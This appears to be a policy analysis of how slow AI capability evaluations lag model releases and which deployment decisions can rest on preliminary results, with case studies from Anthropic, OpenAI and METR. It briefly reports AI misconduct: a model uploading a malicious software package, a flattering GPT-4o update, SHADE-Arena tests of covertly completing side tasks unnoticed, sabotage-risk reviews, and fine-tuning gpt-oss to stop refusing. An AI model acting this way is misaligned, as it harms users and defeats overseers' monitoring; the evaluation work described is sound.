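But running the experiment accounts for only part of the delay. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. The computer-based trial was just as late, though it needed no laboratory. Developers and governments don't have to wait for publication if the researchers show them early results.

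Results from short trials can also come late. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each person spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A trial like this could be run in a few weeks before a launch. But METR published the results on 30 November, more than five months after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had released two successors by then.

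Some trials finish in time. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic tested novices with Claude Opus 4 for its pre-release evaluation, and that the improvement it found contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reported its trial of the model with biologists. These trials were fast because they were small. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

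### How far models move during a test

In METR's November update on how fast AI is improving, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizons of leading models double about every 3.6 months, which means they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

| Months from test to result | Growth in the leading time horizon | If it starts at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 12 hours |
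| 3 | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| 8 | 4.7 times | 47 hours |
| 10 | 6.9 times | 69 hours |

These figures show how far the field moves during a test, not how wrong the test is. If evaluators correctly measure a model's time horizon at 10 hours and publish eight months later, the figure is still right for that model, even though the newest model may have reached 47 hours by then. A quick test that put the same model at 6 hours would be wrong even if it were published immediately. Better elicitation would fix that error but would not shorten the eight-month delay.

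The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a change of that size, the horizons would grow by a factor of between 4.1 and 5.5 over eight months. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

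Time horizons used to grow more slowly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, they would grow about 2.7 times in ten months, compared with 6.9 times at the latest rate. A ten-month delay therefore makes a trial's results much more out of date now than it did when researchers planned the 2025 trials.

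Progress also comes in jumps. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the estimated horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, a larger gain than expected from the current trend. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anywhere from tiny to more than tenfold.

The same multiple also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a 4.7-fold increase can't be converted directly into points of safety margin.

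Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. In Naam's comparison, METR-style estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks models could reliably complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The horizon in OpenAI's own work also grew more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. If practical ability lags in this way, an old test result stays relevant for longer. Time horizons also come mostly from software tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly AI is becoming useful in a biology laboratory.

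### When the tested version is not the released one

Even a result that arrives by launch day may not describe the released model, because the developer may have changed it since the test. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is a well-known case. Readers noticed that "o1" often scored below the older o1-preview on tests of dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi, this was because OpenAI had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint, which it had not made clear.

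An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the tested checkpoint was worse at following instructions and the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". Roon blamed the pace of progress, which required the company to write more system cards, and said the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous rather than to show off their abilities. In an updated card, OpenAI said it had tested a near-final checkpoint. It said later changes were incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, on the same base model, so the earlier results still applied.

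This argument is reasonable for knowledge tests, because training a model to follow instructions is unlikely to teach it much virology, but it is much weaker for agent tasks. In METR's tests, o1 often failed by misusing its tools, and a model that follows instructions and formats better may avoid those failures. Roon's defence also makes the problem worse in one respect, because if the released model was more capable, the published scores were too low, and a test meant to certify safety should not underestimate what a model can do.

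Recent system cards give more detail about which model versions were tested. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its expert sessions and human trials for Mythos Preview had used an earlier snapshot, which it linked to the released model through automated scores.

Readers can now judge whether the results carry over from one version to another, which they couldn't do with o1 at launch. But automated tests can compare two versions only on the abilities they measure. If expert sessions are meant to assess scientific judgment and the question sets don't, similar scores on the question sets can't show that judgment has stayed the same.

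### How gaps in testing hide danger

New models may also reach a level of danger before anyone has a good test for it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a single scale and give each level a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are better. In the model, testers estimate an AI's danger as the highest level at which any test finds it. Tests for levels above the AI's true ability never find danger, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

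If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that testers find nothing in the top d levels of an AI's ability is e^(−kd). For an AI far above the bottom of the scale, testers underestimate its ability by about 1/k levels on average, so halving the detection rate doubles the average underestimate.

In one illustration, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10, set the danger threshold at 5, and assume AI gains one level per time step. They compare strong tests with tests that have a quarter of the detection rate, then examine what happens if testing almost stops above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design harder tests.

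| Tests | Chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold | Average delay when testers do notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The 40% figure follows from the formula, since a detection rate of 0.5 between levels 5 and 6 and 0.1 per level over the remaining four gives e^(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%. The short delays in the last two rows are less reassuring than they look because they exclude cases where testers never notice.

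In the version of Bova and colleagues' model where all the effort goes into tests for extreme danger, testers notice that AI has crossed the threshold about one step later than they would with good tests throughout. Before then, they badly underestimate how close AI is to the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

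The model's numbers are invented, it leaves out false alarms, and real dangers don't lie on one scale. It is useful for showing why an unfinished test is a problem. Evaluators learn less from quick biology tests once AI models outscore the experts, and if a human trial is the only sensitive test left, every month without a trial is a gap of the kind Bova and colleagues describe.

### What a late result is good for

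A trial that finishes after a model's release can still help researchers interpret the quick tests. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that meant a novice could do more in a laboratory with its help. Four new frontier models launched while the trial ran. One of the trial's co-authors considers it infeasible to run such a trial for every release (METR, 2026). Instead, researchers could run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between.

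This works only if the relationship between benchmark scores and real help holds for later models. One trial gives only one point on the curve, and that point may be misleading. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks to find out why AI had helped so little. They looked closely at the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work.

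Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right fragments. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%. The models had often given bad advice on a problem that needs no laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

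The trial's main result therefore can't reassure anyone about 2026 models. A finding of danger would have stayed relevant for longer. If novices had succeeded with mid-2025 models, newer and stronger models would probably have helped them at least as much, and nobody would have needed to repeat the trial to justify safeguards. Bova and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where every AI system released after one that passes a test also passes it. A new model may be weaker in one speciality or have much better filters, but a finding of danger generally still applies even when it arrives late.

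Even an outdated negative result can be useful if the researchers record where people got stuck. For example, evaluators need only an afternoon to test whether a new model can choose DNA fragments correctly. Once models can do this, one of the reasons for the 2025 result no longer applies, and evaluators know this without waiting for another eight-week trial.

Much of the work can also start before the final model exists. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, but that included designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants, none of which depends on which model people will use. A team that had everything ready could run an eight-week trial on an early checkpoint and analyse the results in two more weeks. At the current rate, leading time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in those ten weeks, and the team could use quick tests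 to compare the checkpoint with the released model. The two versions would still differ, but by weeks of changes instead of most of a year's.

Developers can prepare safeguards in the same way. The co-author notes that recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that starts only after a bad result will be too late. The proposal for twice-yearly trials assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit models with downloadable weights.

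Money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for the LAB-Bench question set. The co-author thinks the main shortage is people who can run such trials well. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapons will be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

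Adding another model to a running trial is easy, but it can make the result harder to interpret. Participants in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 for only the last two weeks or so, alongside models they already knew, so the trial can't show what GPT-5 would have done on its own. The co-author suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. This would keep the results current, but fewer people would test each model, and even 77 in the AI group were too few to settle the question in 2025.

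## Which decisions can rest on preliminary results

While a slow trial is still running, a developer has to make some decisions about who may use the model and with what protections, often with only a quick result to go on. That result may be enough, depending on whether the developer can undo the decision and whether a mistake would leave people less protected than before.

A developer can add filters on weak evidence, but it needs the best evidence it can get before it publishes a model's weights. If a quick test wrongly suggests that a model is dangerous and the developer adds filters, some users get worse service until the filters are removed, but nobody is in greater danger. If the test misses a real danger and the developer publishes the weights, people are in greater danger, and the developer can't take the weights back.

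| Decision | Can the developer undo it? | Would a mistake leave people less protected? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding safeguards | Yes | No | A quick test that suggests danger or can't rule it out |
| Internal use | Mostly | Yes, in the company and sometimes outside it | Quick tests, then close monitoring |
| Limited preview | Mostly | Yes, but few people have access | Quick tests and vetted users |
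| General access through the company's servers | Mostly | Yes | Quick tests if there is a wide safety margin or strong safeguards are in place; otherwise thorough tests |
| Removing safeguards | Yes | Yes | Thorough tests |
| Publishing weights | No | Yes | Thorough tests, including attempts to retrain the model for harm |

Developers need the most evidence before publishing a model's weights because, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, people who download them can train away the refusals, add harmful abilities and pass the model on without the developer seeing any of it.

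"Mostly" appears in the table because withdrawing a model stops only its future use. The developer can't erase instructions the model has already given, or make attackers forget the software flaws it found for them. Internal use can also cause harm that withdrawal doesn't undo. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. Shutting down the model would not remove such a package from computers that had already installed it.

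Removing a filter needs more evidence than adding the same one. If removing it turns out to be a mistake, the developer can switch it back on, but people have less protection until somebody notices. Removing a filter for a few vetted users is a smaller step than removing it for everyone.

Holding a model back is also a decision, and it is easy to revise. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend Anthropic's training delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. But a developer can't give users back the time they spent waiting, even if the delay proves unnecessary.

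### A worked example

Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind has a dangerous ability. A quick test catches 60% of the dangerous models and a thorough test catches 90%. Each test also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Quick test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless models that pass | 810 | 810 |
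| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Dangerous models flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 40% | 50% |

Waiting for the thorough test prevents 30 misses per 1,000 models, or 3%. Let L be the harm that a dangerous model would do if the developer released it and never withdrew it, r the share of that harm that withdrawing the model would avoid, and D the cost of the delay. Waiting pays if

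0.03 × L × (1 − r) > D.

If the developer publishes the weights, it can't avoid any of the harm by withdrawing the model (r = 0), so waiting is worthwhile when the possible harm, L, is more than about 33 times the cost of the delay, D. If the developer hosts the model and could avoid 90% of the harm by withdrawing it, L has to be more than about 333 times D. For example, if a delay costs $100 million, the thresholds are about $3.3 billion for published weights and about $33 billion for the hosted model. A developer that expected a harm of $10 billion should then wait before publishing the weights but could release the hosted model after the quick test.

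These figures compare running only the quick test with running only the thorough one, so they don't quite apply to a developer whose model has already passed the quick test. If the thorough test catches everything the quick test does, it would find 30 dangerous models among the 850 that passed, or 3.5%, and waiting for it would be worthwhile once L exceeded about 28 times D when r is 0.

The case for acting early is much stronger when the decision is whether to add safeguards. A model that the quick test flags has only a 40% chance of being dangerous. If safeguards would block 80% of the harm, L, they are worth adding when 0.4 × 0.8 × L exceeds their cost, so L needs to be only about three times the cost. Waiting for the thorough test would raise the chance of danger from 40% to 50%, which would hardly change the decision.

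#### Inputs nobody knows

The case for waiting depends heavily on what share of new models have a dangerous ability, which nobody knows. If the share were 1% instead of 10%, waiting would prevent a miss in only 0.3% of cases. The harm from a miss would then have to exceed 333 times the loss from delay to justify waiting, even for published weights.

The detection rates are just as uncertain. Establishing that a test catches 60% of dangerous models would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. If the thorough test caught only 70% of dangerous models, waiting for it would prevent a miss in 1% of cases, and the threshold for published weights would be 100 times D.

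Estimates of L depend on rare disasters that have not happened, and developers have withdrawn too few models to give a reliable figure for r. The losses from delay are the easiest to estimate, since a developer can forecast its own lost sales. It knows much less about what its users lose, or how many software flaws defenders would have fixed with the model's help.

A developer therefore can't use the formula to decide how long to test. But being able to avoid 90% of the harm after release makes the harm needed to justify waiting ten times larger, whatever the unknown figures are. That is a good reason to treat hosted models and published weights differently, provided that withdrawing a hosted model would avoid most of the harm.

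### Adding safeguards early: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed stronger protections. Its policy at the time required these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 before it had finished assessing whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that assessing a model takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. It said it might return to the earlier protections if further tests showed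 that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ones.

The new protections included classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its servers, which make it harder to steal a large file of model weights unnoticed.

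Anthropic could act on an unfinished assessment because it had begun preparing the protections after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it saw that a later model might soon need them. A developer with nothing ready would have had to delay the launch or release the model without the protections.

Anthropic also had to decide that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4. Wrongly deciding this would have left people less protected, so the judgment needed stronger evidence than the decision to add ASL-3. It was also harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic had not fully defined ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised this gap.

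OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, but it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. During some of SecureBio's other tests, the agent appeared to change. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long research, and its scores fell.

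OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, who answered questions about making two biological agents.

| Topic | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, and it did not find one. Participants used a version of the product meant for the public, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could have done with a model without safeguards.

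OpenAI based its decision mainly on the trend. Its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over it, even if none looked important alone. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without strong protections. NTI, an outside group that works on biosecurity, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

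A developer that relies on safeguards still has to test them. In four rounds of testing OpenAI's safeguards, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. A precautionary rating would have protected nobody if users could easily get around the filters, so a developer that saves time by not determining a model's exact ability may have to spend that time attacking its safeguards.

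### A limited preview: Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had stronger evidence than it had for Opus 4, because tests had already shown that Mythos Preview could hack. More testing might have revealed other abilities but was unlikely to show that the model lacked this one, so Anthropic had no reason to wait before limiting access.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the model's release. It thought the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of biological weapon would have stayed low even with a general release, but it was concerned about hacking. Preliminary evidence can therefore justify holding back a model even when the danger falls outside the thresholds a developer set in advance.

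Such decisions can look excessive later. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compares the restriction with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. But thezvi thinks the delay was reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know what effects the model would have, whereas Anthropic had identified a specific danger.

Anthropic released a model of this class for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after the limited release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this model, Claude Fable 5, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Anthropic gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company had spent the time between the releases building protections that it considered strong enough for general use, and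 had not found its models to be less dangerous than it feared.

A limited preview gives less protection as more people join it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the programme expanded in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Each new partner has staff who could misuse the model and accounts that someone could steal. Evidence that justified access for 50 organisations may not be enough for 200, so a developer should review it before expanding. In a two-step release, such as OpenAI's of GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer should do the same before the wider launch.

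### Publishing weights: gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model in mid-July 2025 but postponed it days before the launch. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and that, once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark said, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in early August, about three weeks late.

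Ordinary tests examine the model a developer plans to release, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can change it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

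They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. In early experiments it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

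| Area | Result after training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the rest |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About the same as o3 on average; 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Still below human experts |
| Hacking challenges | Below o3; training made little difference |
| Simulated network attacks | No successes without hints |

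Biology scores rose substantially, partly because gpt-oss stopped refusing. Hacking scores barely moved, because the model had never refused those tasks and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried other training and sampling methods, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

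OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The company also found that existing open models came close to matching it on most of the biology tests, so publishing the weights would add little to what people could already download.

#### How well the decision fits the rule

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more aggressively than a hosted model would have needed, as the rule recommends, but it was less cautious in interpreting the results. In July, it had rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution because the agent slightly improved on models that were already close to the High threshold. Nineteen days later, it published the weights of gpt-oss, which roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI can't undo the release of weights, so on that basis alone it should have demanded a wider margin for gpt-oss than for ChatGPT agent.

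The best defence of releasing gpt-oss is that comparable open models already existed. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But each open model becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could eventually take open models to the High level, and recommend that developers consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models.

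They may also have achieved less than a determined attacker could. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no real examples of unknown software flaws. They used simple agent software and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. After publication, anyone could try these methods, and OpenAI could not respond by changing the model.

METR (2025) reports that OpenAI considered only those recommendations from outside reviewers that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted. One recommendation exposed a fault in a biology test that had inflated scores, and OpenAI corrected the test and ran the models again. The 14-day limit is hard to justify for a release that nobody can reverse, because a useful two-month check is worth more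 there than for a model OpenAI could later withdraw.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR considered its request only partly addressed. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the retrained model came to High, which is the most important fact in an irreversible decision.

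### What precaution costs legitimate users

The case for adding safeguards early depends on false alarms doing little harm. Critics reply that false alarms burden researchers, doctors and security staff who want to use the model for good purposes.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT agent's filters to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, even if they blocked some safe ones. On a deliberately difficult set of biology examples, about 35% of what the second-stage monitor flagged was harmless, and the monitor still missed about 16% of the dangerous material. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, so these rates don't apply to all users. Red-teamers nonetheless reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology.

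Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on Fable 5 were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests. According to VKTR, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including sessions where they were triggered correctly. A biologist who works on viruses every day may trigger them far more often.

Developers can reduce this burden without weakening everyone's protection. When the Fable 5 filters flag a request, a weaker model answers it, so the user still gets some help. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on. These measures help established institutions more than students or independent researchers, who may have trouble proving they can be trusted.

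The cost of a false alarm also grows with time. If filters cost legitimate users $5 million a month, a false alarm costs $15 million if a thorough test corrects it after three months, and $120 million if it is still uncorrected after two years.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove Opus 4's ASL-3 protections, but nine months later it was still improving them. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. The tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a large laboratory trial had not settled the question. Anthropic considered the cost of the protections reasonable, but found that its uncertainty about the risk made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

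The objection is a better argument for limiting precaution than for waiting for proof. A developer that adds safeguards on preliminary evidence should state what result would let it remove them, fund the work needed to get that result, and measure how many legitimate requests the safeguards block in the meantime.

Precaution does more harm when it keeps weights private, because a filtered service doesn't let researchers modify the model on their own computers. Ben Brooks argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that invoking speculative risks to keep the most capable models behind paywalls could create a kind of "digital feudalism". The formula includes this loss in D, and a long enough delay could make waiting the wrong choice. But a few weeks of testing does far less harm than a permanent ban. A developer could also host a model for several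 months, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if it found nothing alarming.

### How often developers withdraw a model

The rule also assumes that developers will withdraw a hosted model that proves dangerous. If they won't, the release is little better than an irreversible one. Developers may be reluctant to withdraw a model because customers build products on it, revenue depends on it, and competitors would take the business.

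A developer can avoid harm by withdrawing a model only if it discovers the danger, decides to act and does so in time. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of discovering the danger and a 60% chance of then withdrawing the model, and that withdrawal would prevent 90% of the harm. Then r is only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. In the worked example, waiting would be worthwhile once L exceeded about 46 times D. That threshold is much closer to the 33 for published weights than to the 333 for a model whose developer can avoid 90% of the harm.

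Companies have withdrawn models and updates after release. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that the model had become too flattering. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, following the government's export control order. Both cases show that a company can quickly take a widely used model or update offline. But the companies were responding to user complaints and a government order, so neither case shows that a developer would do the same because a slow capability test, finished after launch, gave a worrying result.

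The value of r also depends on the danger. OpenAI expects that someone building a biological weapon would need to use the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice and close the account. An attacker who asks a model for a way into a computer network might use the answer the same day. A developer can therefore rely more on later correction for biology than for hacking, as long as it monitors use closely enough to spot a pattern.

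A developer can raise r before launch by writing down which results would make it restrict the model, naming who will decide, and keeping an older model ready to take over. It can also plan for partial restrictions, which disrupt customers less than a full withdrawal and so are easier to order. Fable 5, for example, passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could respond to a bad test result by passing on more kinds of requests, without taking the whole service offline.

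## What to do when later results contradict earlier ones

A developer that launches a model on preliminary results should expect to revise some of them. The right response depends on what turned out to be wrong. The model may be more or less capable than reported, or its capabilities may be as reported but its safeguards weaker. The test may also have been faulty, which puts the score of every model tested with it in doubt.

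| What changed | What to do first | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Ability is higher than reported | Tighten safeguards or access while staff investigate | Later models that the developer cleared by comparison with this one |
| Ability is lower than reported | Keep the safeguards until a thorough test confirms the result | Whether refusals or broken tools caused the low score |
| Safeguards are weaker than reported | Close the gap | Records of what users did while it was open |
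| The test was faulty | Correct the test and rerun old and new models | Every decision that relied on the old scores |

Developers can easily forget to recheck later models. If a developer cleared models B and C because they scored below model A, and A then proves dangerous, the developer has to reassess all three.

### METR's corrected time horizons

In January 2026, METR recalculated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the old and new figures side by side, in minutes, with 95% ranges.

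| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The tasks it removed or changed were generally confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The new software made less difference than the new tasks.

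After the revision, the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the top of the range fell from about 21 hours to about 12. A developer that plans for the worst plausible case would therefore have found the model less worrying. For GPT-5, both figures rose.

The estimated growth rate also changed, because estimates for recent models rose and those for older models fell. On the new figures, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. The two corrections multiply in a forecast. A forecaster who started from GPT-5's old estimate and the old growth rate would have expected a leading time horizon of about 4.9 hours after 180 days. The new figures give about 9.2 hours, although the models themselves had not changed. A developer that used such forecasts to decide how often to test would have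 needed a much wider safety margin.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so some, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, had only an old estimate. That was higher than GPT-5's old estimate, but a reader who compared it with GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes would think the later model was weaker. Labeling each number with the version of the method used helps prevent this mistake.

### Two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6

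Written arguments that a model is safe also need version labels. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions of its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company gave METR an unredacted report on 11 February, received a draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the objections that the revision resolved, including two significant and six minor ones.

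METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion both times. METR (2026) published the two reviews together and recommended the one that covered the original report. The later review alone would not have shown readers how many weaknesses Anthropic's argument originally had. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence Anthropic could not have had at launch.

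SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about Opus 4.6's ability to do this, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

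Another error took longer to find. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Five of them first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic questioned those five again, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers.

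That was wrong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the survey had 15 negative answers and one missing. The negative answers were also weak evidence, because the lowest option on the form covered any probability below 50%.

METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The review did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had been using for a month by the time METR published.

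### A figure just below a threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. Under its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

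"Less than two" was therefore a fair description of the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report applied to.

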